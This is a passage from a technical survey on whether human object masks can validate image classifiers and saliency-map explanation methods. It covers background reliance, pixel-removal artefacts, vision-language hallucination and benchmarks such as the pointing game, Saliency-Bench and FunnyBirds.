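That last figure has a natural causal reading. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) uses two probabilities for a feature $x$ and an answer $y$, where a prime means "absent" and a subscript means "if someone set it so":

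$$\mathrm{suf}=P(y_x\mid x',y'),\qquad \mathrm{nec}=P(y'_{x'}\mid x,y)$$

A feature's sufficiency is the chance that adding it would produce the answer in a case that had neither the feature nor the answer. Its necessity is the chance that removing it would change the answer in a case that had both. The insect background has a sufficiency of about 0.52, even though the object's mask excludes all of it.

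Xiao and colleagues estimate that a network trained on the original pictures needs the background to classify about 35% of them correctly. They count a picture if the network classifies it correctly when intact but fails on the same object against a random background. The estimate is probably too high, because a random background can add misleading evidence as well as remove useful evidence, and the pasted edges cause some errors by themselves.

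### Adding noise to the object or its surroundings

A gentler test leaves everything in place and degrades one region at a time. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built RIVAL10 for this purpose. It contains 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with masks of the whole object and of 18 attributes, such as wings, wheels and horns. They added random noise either inside or outside the object's mask, at seven strengths, and compared the two accuracies:

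$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

In relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), $a_{\text{bg}}$ is accuracy with a noisy background, $a_{\text{fg}}$ is accuracy with a noisy object, and $\bar a$ is their average. If the two accuracies are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. If they are 95% and 85%, it is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. The second network has a smaller gap but a higher score, because the largest possible gap is smaller for a network that stays accurate under both kinds of noise (0.2, compared with 0.6 for the first network).

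Most networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise in the background, but this varied greatly by class. For ships and birds, background noise often harmed classification more, and in the worst cases the saliency maps highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds.

ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks had the lowest scores. This complicates using saliency to judge what a network relies on, because one such network had the most human-like gradient maps in the ClickMe comparison, and the Grad-CAM maps of such networks also overlapped well with the objects in RIVAL10. More generally, Moayeri and colleagues found that overlap was similar across networks whose sensitivity to noise differed widely.

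Noise hides the original background but also adds a new texture, so a network could fail on a noisy background even if it never used the original. The researchers therefore also painted the backgrounds plain grey. The adversarially trained ResNets were again among the networks that lost the most accuracy, so the noise alone doesn't explain their losses. They might still do worse with any altered background, whether or not they used the original.

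### Labelling a network's features as core or spurious

Object masks are drawn without reference to any network, whereas Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, started from a network's features. They selected the five units in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that contributed most to each of 232 ImageNet classes. Online workers saw the five pictures that activated a unit most strongly, with heatmaps, and decided whether the highlighted feature belonged to the main object, to another object or to the background. Five workers judged each of the 1,160 features, and a majority classed 160 of them as spurious, meaning not part of the main object.

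The units' activation maps then served as soft masks for many more pictures, 52,521 in all. When workers checked the 160 spurious features, most agreed for 152 of them that the maps still highlighted the same thing on these further pictures. This method saves annotators work because they label a feature once instead of marking it in every photograph. A follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), covers all 1,000 classes and reports that 630 of 5,000 features are spurious, with at least one spurious feature in 357 classes.

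Singla and Feizi used the masks to test other networks by adding noise to one feature at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised drakes (male ducks) 95.4% of the time. Noise on any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on at least one spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature did. Across four ordinary networks, noise on all the core features together lowered accuracy about as much, on average, as noise on all the spurious ones.

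The drake result is strong evidence that the network uses the water, but weaker evidence that it doesn't need the duck. Corrupting only the head leaves the body visible, just as removing one wheel leaves the other, so each core feature may look unimportant even if the network needs at least one of them.

The "spurious" labels are also narrower than the word suggests, because workers decided only whether a feature was part of the object, not whether it was good evidence for the class. They judged all five features spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". A space bar without the keyboard around it is just a strip of plastic, so it is sensible for a classifier to use the neighbouring keys.

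### Classifying from scraps

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) give reasons to doubt that classifiers need the features people mark. If classifiers can succeed without those features, even a good mask may not limit what they rely on. Using CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, Carter and colleagues repeatedly removed the pixels that mattered least to a network's confidence until only 5% of each image, about 50 pixels, remained. The remaining pixels look like scattered dots.

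| Pictures used in training | Pictures used in testing | ResNet18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 95.2% |
| Whole | 5% of pixels, chosen by the network | 94.8% |
| Whole | 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 10.1% |
| 5%, chosen by the network | 5%, chosen by the network | 95.0% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 5%, chosen at random | 51.3% |

Four people classified 100 pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels and were right 19.2% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, a network trained and tested on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for an ordinary network on whole pictures. The pixels it needed often lay outside the object; for a pizza, they traced the plate and the table.

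Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, and conclude from the retrained networks that the pixel subsets are real statistical patterns in the dataset. Another possible explanation is that, because a trained network chose which pixels to keep, their arrangement may encode that network's answer, which a new network could learn to decode. Consistent with this, a second ResNet18 trained on whole images reached only 25.8% accuracy on the subsets chosen by the first. Random subsets avoid this problem because their arrangement contains no information about the label. The 51% accuracy from a random 5% of pixels is less striking, but it is clearer evidence that very sparse pixels carry a usable signal.

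A network that can classify a picture from 50 dots may still use the other 950 or so pixels when they are visible. The experiment tests only whether the dots are sufficient for classification, not whether they are necessary.

Even so, the result limits what a mask can establish. A bird's outline contains thousands of pixels, and some meaningless scatter among them may be enough for the right answer. A network that uses only pixels inside the outline could still rely on features no ornithologist would recognise. Carter and colleagues warn that methods that push explanations towards human expectations could hide this from users.

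### When the background is legitimate evidence

A mask that excludes the background removes information when the background helps predict the label beyond what the object's pixels provide. Whether to remove that information depends on how stable the relation between background and label is, as a small calculation can show.

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and a blurred bird looks twice as likely to be a waterbird. If 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds appear over water, seeing water multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 9, from 2:1 to 18:1, which raises the probability from 67% to 95%. A classifier restricted to the bird misses that improvement. Now suppose the relation is reversed at a new site, where 10% of waterbirds and 90% of landbirds appear over water. The correct probability for the same bird over water is then 18% (odds of 2:9), but a classifier that learned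 the old relation still outputs 95%, which is much more harmful than the restricted classifier's 67%.

If the photograph is sharp and the bird alone gives odds of 1,000 to 1, the background hardly matters at either site. Context is therefore both most useful and most risky when the object is small, blurred or hidden.

Experiments support both answers. In one test, *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) compares a classifier that uses only the object with one that uses only the background. Each misclassifies about 2.2% of the pictures, and a combination of the two misclassifies 1.0%. Part of the background classifier's success may come from the shape or size of the hole where the object was. Xiao and colleagues measured an effect of this kind. Their network, trained only on cut-out objects, was 23% accurate on backgrounds with the object's box covered up, about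 twice the rate of guessing.

By contrast, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that blanking out the background is a simple and effective remedy on several datasets with misleading backgrounds, including Waterbirds, if some method can first find the right object. On ImageNet-9, training a network on images with random backgrounds raised its accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered its accuracy on the originals.

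The intended use, rather than the mask, should determine whether a classifier may rely on the background. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) partly takes this approach by separating test datasets where the background is important from those where it is uninformative or adversarial. A classifier for a camera fixed at one lake can reasonably use the lake as evidence. If a classifier is meant for unknown places, it should learn not to rely on the background, and object outlines are a good way to teach it this.

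The decision is harder in expert tasks, because annotators can't mark evidence that nobody has noticed. The networks that Sourget and colleagues trained on X-rays without lungs lost most of their ability to classify images at another hospital. If they had kept that ability, the better conclusion would have been that the annotations were incomplete, and penalizing everything outside the lungs would have suppressed a real finding.

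Skin cancer is an intermediate case. Carter and colleagues mention a classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, which dermatologists had placed beside lesions they already suspected. The ruler is informative in that clinic because its presence reflects a doctor's suspicion, but it would be useless for patients no dermatologist has examined, who most need a classifier. A human mask can't distinguish undiscovered signs of disease from traces of the doctor's judgement, since both lie outside the mask. Comparing the classifier's predictions with biopsy results could distinguish them, if the patients were photographed before any examination.

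### Artefacts of removing pixels

All these tests assume that removing a region takes information away and adds none. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) show in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this assumption can fail badly. When they blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 began to predict "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", even when they removed the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the image missing, its predictions were largely unrelated to the content. A changed prediction after such an edit is therefore poor evidence that the missing region was necessary.

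The same bias can have medical consequences. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but classifies the scan as healthy when irrelevant parts are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. A sufficiency test would wrongly indicate that the tumour isn't enough for the diagnosis.

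Researchers have tried several remedies, each with its own weakness:

- With a vision transformer, the researcher can leave patches out instead of painting them black. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer then mostly kept its answer or chose a related one. Ordinary convolutional networks can't skip patches in this way.
- Training on pictures with half the patches missing made the ResNet far more tolerant. But the test then describes the retrained network, which may rely on different evidence from the original.
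- Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and adjust its output scores $z$ to $Wz+b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ so that answers on damaged pictures match those on intact ones. This is cheap and needs no access to the network's interior. However, the fitting also rewards the original answer when the damage has removed the tumour itself, so the correction could hide part of the effect that the test should measure.
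- Filling the gap with plausible content avoids black patches. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) fills it with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels and tests sufficiency with 10% and 20% of the picture visible. Image generators produce more realistic fillings but can reintroduce the evidence. Xiao and colleagues avoided them for this reason, since a generator might learn that the best way to complete a flower is to put an insect on it.

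Repeating a test with a different kind of filling helps show whether the result depends on the filling. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description through Counterfactual Semantic Saliency* (2026) removed objects with one image generator, then regenerated all the pictures with another of a very different design. The main findings held, so they are unlikely to be artifacts of one generator.

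Adding noise, as in RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet, keeps the content partly visible and works better with inexact masks. Singla and Feizi chose it because their networks had never trained on pictures with black regions. However, noise rarely removes a feature completely, so it measures how sensitive the network is to the feature rather than whether the feature is strictly necessary.

### Vision-language models of 2025 and 2026

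Most of these experiments used networks trained only to classify. Models that learn from images and text together could behave differently, because captions mention backgrounds as well as objects. Recent tests suggest that these models' answers also depend on the image outside an object's mask.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) applies the Waterbirds idea to CLIP and the related model SigLIP, using 23,176 composite pictures. The bird's position and size stay fixed while the background changes either from land to water or to another example of the same type. The study measures how far each change moves the margin, the model's preference for its original answer. Changing the type of background moved the margin 1.67 and 1.56 times as far as a same-type change for two CLIP models, and 1.39 times as far for SigLIP. The type of background therefore matters, but same-type changes, which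 should make no difference, still moved the margin 60 to 72% as far as changes of type did.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion about CLIP and SigLIP models. Some of its changes to the images caused errors that suggest general fragility more than reliance on the background. Models trained on carefully filtered data relied less on backgrounds, but size alone didn't guarantee robustness. A mask that excludes the background would address only the errors that come from relying on it.

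A more basic problem with larger models that answer questions in words is that they can report an object that isn't in the picture. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced an object in a picture with a different one and asked whether the original was present, so the correct answer was always no. Qwen3-VL answered yes in 27 to 35% of cases, depending on its size, Gemma 3 in 50%, and the older LLaVA-1.5 in 63%. Some of these errors may come from a general tendency to answer yes, which asking the same question about an unrelated scene would reveal.

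*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests the role of context more directly, using pictures that show an object's usual surroundings without the object. The original model reported the missing object in 56 to 65% of cases, and further training to weaken these associations cut the rate to between 12 and 23%. In these pictures, the surroundings were often enough to produce the answer, and an object mask would have been empty. Context can also help recognition, according to the study, so lowering the rate is useful only if the model still recognises objects that are present. All the models named here have openly available weights and at most 32 billion parameters, so the rates may be quite different for the strongest systems of late 2026.

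## Can human masks be used to score explanation methods?

Researchers also use human masks to compare explanation methods. They run several methods on the same classifier and rank them by how well their saliency maps match the masks. This ranking doesn't reliably measure faithfulness, because many classifiers also use the background, and a map that correctly shows this can match the mask poorly.

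### Two causes of a high score

Suppose one classifier recognises waterbirds by the bird and another by the lake. A faithful explanation method highlights whatever the classifier used, while an unfaithful one highlights the most prominent object in any picture. Scored against outlines of the birds, they would do as follows:

| | Faithful method | Method that always highlights the main object |
|---|---|---|
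| Classifier uses the bird | High score | High score |
| Classifier uses the lake | Low score | High score |

Suppose a classifier uses the bird in 60% of pictures and the lake in the other 40%. An explanation method that faithfully shows what the classifier used can match about 60% of the human bird outlines, while an unfaithful method that highlights the bird regardless can match nearly all of them and so score higher. Low scores are also ambiguous, because they can result from either an inaccurate explanation or a classifier that relies on something other than the bird.

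According to DFKI, comparing explanations with human masks assumes that an accurate classifier must be using the intended evidence. DFKI's catalogue also cites a recommendation to score only pictures that the classifier labels correctly and confidently. This removes some irrelevant cases, but a classifier that relies on a shortcut is also correct and confident on typical pictures, such as a tern over a lake.

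Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, argue that scores against masks mainly grade the model. They took a network trained to recognise findings in chest X-rays and fine-tuned it with an extra loss that moved its Grad-CAM maps either towards radiologists' masks or away from them. The hit rate is the share of X-rays in which the map's highest point falls inside the mask:

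| Fine-tuning | Collapsed lung tissue: AUC | Hit rate | Widened centre of the chest: AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Towards the masks | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Away from the masks | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The experiment used Grad-CAM throughout, and the networks classified about equally well. A hit rate of 0.11 or 0.93 therefore describes Grad-CAM combined with a particular network, not Grad-CAM alone. Because the loss acted directly on the maps, the experiment doesn't show that the basis for the networks' classifications changed.

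Tuning had less effect on other explanation methods. In a larger test, Baniecki and colleagues combined three networks with four methods that work on the input pixels. The share of saliency inside the masks differed by at most 0.17 between networks tuned towards the masks and networks tuned away from them. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, the difference was at most about 0.01.

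### The pointing game

The hit rate is better known as the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced. For $N$ pictures with saliency maps $E_i$ and marked regions $A_i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{PG}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\arg\max E_i\in A_i\big]$$

Zhang and colleagues wanted maps that distinguish the objects in a picture. If a photograph shows an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" should peak on the elephant. Their method subtracts a map for "not an elephant", which cancels whatever the two maps have in common. A mask is the right standard for this purpose because someone who wants to find the elephant doesn't care how the classifier recognised it.

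The same score is misleading as a test of faithfulness. In one family photograph used by Zhang and colleagues, the map for "father" concentrates mostly on the child. They suggest that the classifier may depend strongly on the presence of a child to identify a father. The map would count as a miss if scored against an outline of the man, although it may have revealed something true about the classifier.

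The pointing game checks only whether a saliency map's highest-valued pixel falls inside the human mask. Unlike with IoU, a map that highlights only the head of a tern on a lake can therefore get full credit. But a map can also score a hit when most of its saliency is on the lake. Large objects are easy to hit by chance, since a random point will land on an object that fills 40% of the image 40% of the time.

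*What You See is What You Classify* (2022) also reports segmentation scores for an empty map, a uniform half-strength map and a map that covers the whole picture. These baselines are useful because some measures favour small maps and others favour very large ones.

### Layered masks and user ratings

A graded human map should be a better standard than an outline for measuring plausibility. Mohseni and colleagues tested this with their layered masks, which combine the regions that ten people circled. They computed Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs and scored each map by its average pixel-by-pixel difference from the layered mask and then from an exact outline. They also asked 200 online participants to rate from 1 to 10 how well the maps explained the object.

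The scores from the two kinds of mask had a correlation of 0.90. User ratings correlated more strongly with the layered-mask scores (0.43) than with the outline scores (0.27), so people seem to prefer maps that emphasise the parts other people emphasise, such as the face. The size of the difference between these two correlations is uncertain, because the paper reports a weaker significance level for the larger one, which can't be right if both come from the same 100 pictures.

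The ratings were also biased. No participant gave any map fewer than 3 points, even when the map scored very low against both masks. In those low-scoring cases, the picture contained several cats or dogs and the map highlighted only one. Participants also objected more to maps that missed part of the animal than to maps that extended into the background. They rated LIME maps lower than Grad-CAM maps of the same classifier, and the mask scores didn't account for the difference. LIME's maps look blocky and Grad-CAM's look smooth, so appearance may have influenced the ratings.

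Tolerance of background saliency is the most worrying of these biases for someone trying to detect a shortcut, because users may approve of a map that shows the classifier using the lake as long as the map also covers the bird. Mohseni and colleagues state that their benchmark isn't meant to measure fidelity to the model, and they assume that the explanations are already faithful, so their results are best read as a comparison of three ways to measure plausibility.

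### Comparing maps with a second group of radiologists

Even a perfect explanation method couldn't match masks on which experts disagree. CheXlocalize, the X-ray dataset that Baniecki and colleagues used, includes a benchmark that accounts for this disagreement. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings in the test images, and three others independently marked the same findings. The agreement between the two groups shows how well a human expert would score.

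The benchmark covers seven saliency methods. Grad-CAM with a DenseNet gave the best results overall, but its average IoU was 24% lower and its average hit rate 29% lower than those of the second group of radiologists. The gap was widest for lung lesions, which are often small. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the networks classified with an AUC of 0.97, but the maps had an IoU of only 0.16 and a hit rate of 0.36.

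The coarseness of Grad-CAM probably explains part of the gap for devices. For a tube 8 pixels wide and map cells 32 pixels wide, a map that highlights exactly the cells the tube runs through would have an IoU of about 8/32, or 0.25, even if the network used the whole tube and nothing else. But coarseness can't fully explain why the highest point so often missed the device.

The maps had a higher IoU than the second group of radiologists on collapsed lung tissue and consolidation, but this doesn't mean that the network located these findings better than a doctor. Both findings have hazy borders, and the eye-tracking study of radiologists found that experts' markings of them overlap poorly. A large, smooth blob may overlap with one expert's outline more than another expert's outline does. The maps did not beat the radiologists on hit rate for any finding.

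A human benchmark of this kind separates the maps' shortcomings from the effect of disagreement between experts, but it can't show whether those shortcomings come from the network or the saliency method, as the original study acknowledges. The maps matched the masks somewhat better when the network was more confident (a rank correlation of 0.29), which suggests that some low scores come from networks that had not found the abnormality.

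### Saliency-Bench

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) combines eight annotated datasets with about 56,000 images and measures both faithfulness and agreement with the masks. The tasks include telling men from women and finding lung nodules, tumours and forbidden items in luggage. People marked the relevant regions in five of the datasets. In the other three, which show pets, actions and everyday objects, the masks are foreground segmentations used in place of human explanations.

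The benchmark uses the insertion test for faithfulness, starting from a blank image. The table shows the results for one network, ResNet-18, on telling men from women:

| Method | IoU | Pointing game | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
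| RISE | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

Integrated gradients had the highest IoU and the lowest score on the other two measures. Anyone who chose a method by its overlap with the human masks would have picked the one that did worst on faithfulness. RISE did well on all three measures, but its insertion score needs some caution because RISE hides random parts of the picture and records the classifier's response, which is close to what the insertion test does, and the same researchers designed both.

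Across the six methods and two convolutional networks, the correlation between IoU and insertion ranged from 0.24 to 0.83, so plausibility and faithfulness tended to rise together in this benchmark, but often only loosely. These correlations don't remove the ambiguity in the two-by-two table. If a classifier uses the object in most pictures, good maps will score well on both measures. The measures will disagree on the pictures where it uses something else, and those are the pictures where a correct explanation matters most.

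Some of the published results are hard to reconcile. With ResNet-18 on the everyday objects, Grad-CAM had an average IoU of 0.50, but its highest point fell on the object only 22% of the time. IoU can't exceed the share of the highlighted area that lies on the object, so on average at least half of that area was on the object. That makes it surprising, though possible, that the peak missed so often. The text also describes Grad-CAM as better than the other methods on the medical scans, but in the table it has the lowest IoU of the six on both medical datasets. The main lesson, that the ranking depends on the measure, doesn't rest on these details.

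### Benchmarks with built-in evidence

Researchers can avoid human judgement by creating pictures in which they know what determines the label. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) did this with questions about computer-generated scenes in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. If a scene contains one sphere and the question asks for its colour, the sphere is the evidence, and the program that drew the scene can mark its exact pixels. Arras et al. compared ten explanation methods, and some of their conclusions contradict earlier comparisons.

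This design gives a guarantee that human masks can't. Let $x_{\text{out}}$ be everything outside the mask and $y$ the label. If the designers make sure that

$$p(y\mid x_{\text{out}})=p(y)$$

then the rest of the picture contains no information about the label. A classifier that does better than guessing must use something inside the mask.

A classifier may use parts of the image outside the mask, and may not use everything inside it. To name the colour of a sphere, it may have to inspect the other objects and rule them out. If it does, some saliency on a nearby cube would be accurate. A classifier that guesses among eight possible colours is also right one time in eight, without using the sphere at all.

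The guarantee also fails if the training data contains a shortcut, because the network may then use something other than what the designers intended. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews 16 image benchmarks with artificial ground truth ("SAIG" stands for synthetic artificial intelligence ground truth), including Decoy MNIST, which treats the digit as the correct explanation. But the ordinary network that Ross and colleagues trained on Decoy MNIST relied heavily on the grey square, so a faithful map of that network should highlight the square and would score badly.

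Several of the reviewed benchmarks address this by controlling the classifier as well as the pictures. One uses a transparent classifier that checks for a simple pattern, so the reasons for its output are known exactly. Others arrange photographs of different classes in a grid and measure how much saliency for "dog" falls on the dog's photograph. One version modifies the network so that the neighbouring photographs can't influence the score for "dog", so any saliency on them must be an error.

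*FunnyBirds* (2023) instead measures which parts of an image each classifier uses. It contains 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species, each with a particular combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The software that generates the images can draw the same bird without one of its parts. A part's importance is the change in the classifier's output when that part is removed, so the correct importance scores differ between classifiers.

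Suppose a classifier gives the right species a score of 0.9 for the whole bird, 0.3 without the beak and 0.85 without the tail. The beak then has an importance of 0.6 and the tail 0.05, so a faithful explanation should rank the beak first even if an expert would have chosen the tail. Redrawing the bird without its beak also avoids the black patches that distort deletion tests on photographs. But like any test that removes one thing at a time, this method can miss redundant evidence.

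*FunnyBirds* explains that its benchmark uses whole parts partly because people perceive pictures in terms of concepts rather than pixels. As a result, maps that differ only in which pixels of the same beak they highlight get the same score.

Which method performs best varies across benchmarks with built-in evidence. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found 32 methods in the 16 studies and "a clear lack of consensus" on which was best, which they attribute to differences in the networks and datasets. Eleven of the benchmarks also work only with their own fixed images, and a method that finds the correct shape on a plain background may not do as well on a photograph of a marsh.

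### Do the maps depend on the network at all?

Some explanation methods fail a much simpler test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) checked whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In their model randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In their data randomisation test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

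Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps whether the weights were trained or random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by the Grad-CAM map, did too. Adebayo and colleagues compare these methods to an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using a classifier. Its output looks much like a saliency map and often highlights the parts that seem relevant to the label.

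An edge detector is a real example of the unfaithful method in the two-by-two table. It can score well against human masks because objects tend to have more edges than sky or water.

For integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately after randomisation, but the sizes stayed similar and the bird in the example picture was still visible. Multiplying by the input explains much of this similarity. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels have a value of 0, so the product is 0 there whatever the weights are. Even an untrained network therefore produces a map in the shape of the digit, which would count as a hit nearly every time in a pointing game that used the digit as the mask.

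This may also help explain why LRP maps hardly moved in Baniecki and colleagues' experiment. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one common form of LRP equals the product of gradient and input in networks with only ReLU units and no bias terms. The proof doesn't cover the transformers in that experiment, so this is only a partial explanation. Stable maps may depend more on the picture than on the network, so stability isn't necessarily a good sign.

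Later work questions how much a failed test means. If a picture has one object on a plain background, the maps for trained and random networks may both highlight the object because there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed these modified checks, highlighting the right object for each network and producing maps that differed from those of a random network. Ordinary gradients also passed.

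The two results are compatible. Guided backpropagation can evidently respond to what a network has learned, but on ordinary photographs its maps look much the same whether or not the network has been trained. Someone using it to debug a classifier on such photographs should still be cautious.

Researchers still use the two original tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both to networks that locate objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the model randomisation test to the maps of a new transformer, finds that they change greatly, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses. That conclusion goes too far, because a method that turned the weights into random dots would also produce a different map for every network. Passing the test rules out one kind of failure but doesn't show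 that a map is correct.

### "Why a dog?" and "why a husky?"

Even with a faithful method and a careful annotator, the map and the mask may answer different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies these questions along two dimensions. A question can concern a single class ("Why a husky?") or a group of classes ("Why a dog?"). It can also concern a label on its own or in contrast to an alternative ("Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"). Standard benchmarks rarely specify which question they are testing.

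The regions people mark can depend on which alternatives they are considering. In the Bubbles game, for example, players chose different regions when the alternative species changed. Similarly, an outline of the whole animal is a reasonable answer to "Why a dog?", but a mask of the facial markings better answers "Why a husky?" A benchmark that uses the outline as ground truth will give a lower score to an explanation that highlights only the markings, even though it may accurately answer the narrower question.

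Elisha and colleagues propose four deletion tests that take the question into account. For "Why a dog?", they black out the most salient share $\alpha$ of the pixels, giving the picture $x_\alpha$, and measure the average fall in probability across all the classes in the group $G$:

$$\mathrm{PGS}=\mathrm{AUC}_{\alpha}\Big[\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k\in G}\big(f_k(x)-f_k(x_\alpha)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the group contains only huskies and malamutes, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. Blacking out the markings on the dog's face changes these to 0.3 and 0.6. The probability of "husky" has halved, so the markings are good evidence for the breed. But the average fall for the group is (0.3 − 0.3)/2, or 0, because the total probability of "dog" is still 0.9. A map that highlights the markings is therefore right for explaining the "husky" prediction but useless for explaining the "dog" prediction.

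In tests on four networks, a method called iterated integrated attributions came first on all four new measures. Elisha and colleagues also report that explanations of groups scored higher than explanations of single classes, and infer that groups are easier to explain. That inference is doubtful, because the formulas average over different numbers of classes and the scores aren't on a common scale.

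Their treatment of an older contrastive measure is also a little circular. The same method, which some of them had helped to develop, came only third on that measure, and they take this as evidence that the measure is flawed. The argument about questions doesn't depend on which method scores best, and it applies to both human masks and deletion tests.

### Choosing a benchmark for a claim

A good result supports a different claim about an explanation method in each kind of test:

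| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines and the pointing game | The maps can locate objects | Whether the classifier used the objects |
| Layered human masks | The maps emphasise what people emphasise | Whether they are faithful |
| User ratings | People find the maps convincing | How much depends on appearance |
| A second group of experts | The maps match experts about as well as other experts do | Whether a shortfall comes from the network or the method |
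| Built-in evidence | The method finds the evidence when the classifier has little else to use | Performance on photographs |
| Removing parts, as in FunnyBirds | The maps rank parts by their effect on this classifier | Redundant evidence and finer detail |
| Randomisation tests | The maps depend on what the network learned | Whether they are correct |
| Deletion tests for a stated question | The highlighted pixels affect that particular choice | Artefacts of deleting pixels |

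A researcher would need at least a randomisation test and a test in which the classifier's reasons are known or measured to recommend an explanation method as faithful. High agreement with human masks adds little evidence of faithfulness. It matters more when the goal is to locate objects or to produce maps that people will accept, though aiming for acceptance is dangerous if the maps are wrong.

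### Alignment scores as audits of a classifier

If scores against masks mainly reflect the quality of the model, researchers can use them to evaluate models. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan do this in *Explanation Alignment*. They keep the saliency method fixed, average the scores over a dataset, and report the result alongside accuracy. They aim to find classifiers that are right for the wrong reasons, without having to guess in advance which shortcut a classifier uses.

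The first experiment used two networks trained on handwritten digits with a small coloured square in the corner. For one network, each digit was matched to a colour, and for the other the colours were random. Both were at least 98% accurate on test pictures with matching colours. The highest point of the gradient map fell on the digit in 70% of pictures for the network trained with random colours, but in only 5% for the network trained with matching colours. When the test colours were random, the accuracy of the network trained with matching colours fell to 46%, which confirms that it had been using the square.

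They then trained networks to recognise smiles. One training set linked hair colour to smiling, as in the CRAYON study. The resulting network was 94% accurate on similar test pictures and 66% accurate on balanced ones, and its Grad-CAM maps never peaked on the mouth. Maps from a network trained on balanced data peaked there in 26% of pictures.

In both experiments, the masks correctly singled out the faulty network. But a third experiment shows how easily such an audit can raise a false alarm. Bang and colleagues trained three more networks on the balanced smile data and compared their maps with several parts of the face:

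| Network | Accuracy | Peak on the mouth | Peak on the nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% |

Judged by the mouth alone, network B looks about as bad as the network that had learned hair colour, even though it had no such shortcut to learn and was nearly as accurate as the others. Bang and colleagues point out that people can also recognise a smile from the eyes and cheeks, so a fair audit needs masks for every acceptable kind of evidence. They also suggest that the differences could help someone choose a network, for example one that doesn't need the mouth if people will be wearing face masks. It would be wise to check first that network B copes better than network A on test pictures with the mouths covered.

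Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) also want explanations to help people choose between models that perform equally well, which they call a Rashomon set. A single mask is a poor standard here because a faithful method should give different maps for models that use different evidence. Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a way to evaluate explanations without ground truth.

Audits also need comparable maps. Bang and colleagues scored 195 networks trained on ImageNet against the dataset's object boxes. The average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with input gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so scores from different saliency methods can't be compared. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks with input gradients, at least partly because their gradients form rectangular patches. Choosing between IoU and the pointing game mattered much less, since both ranked the networks similarly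 (rank correlation of 0.90).

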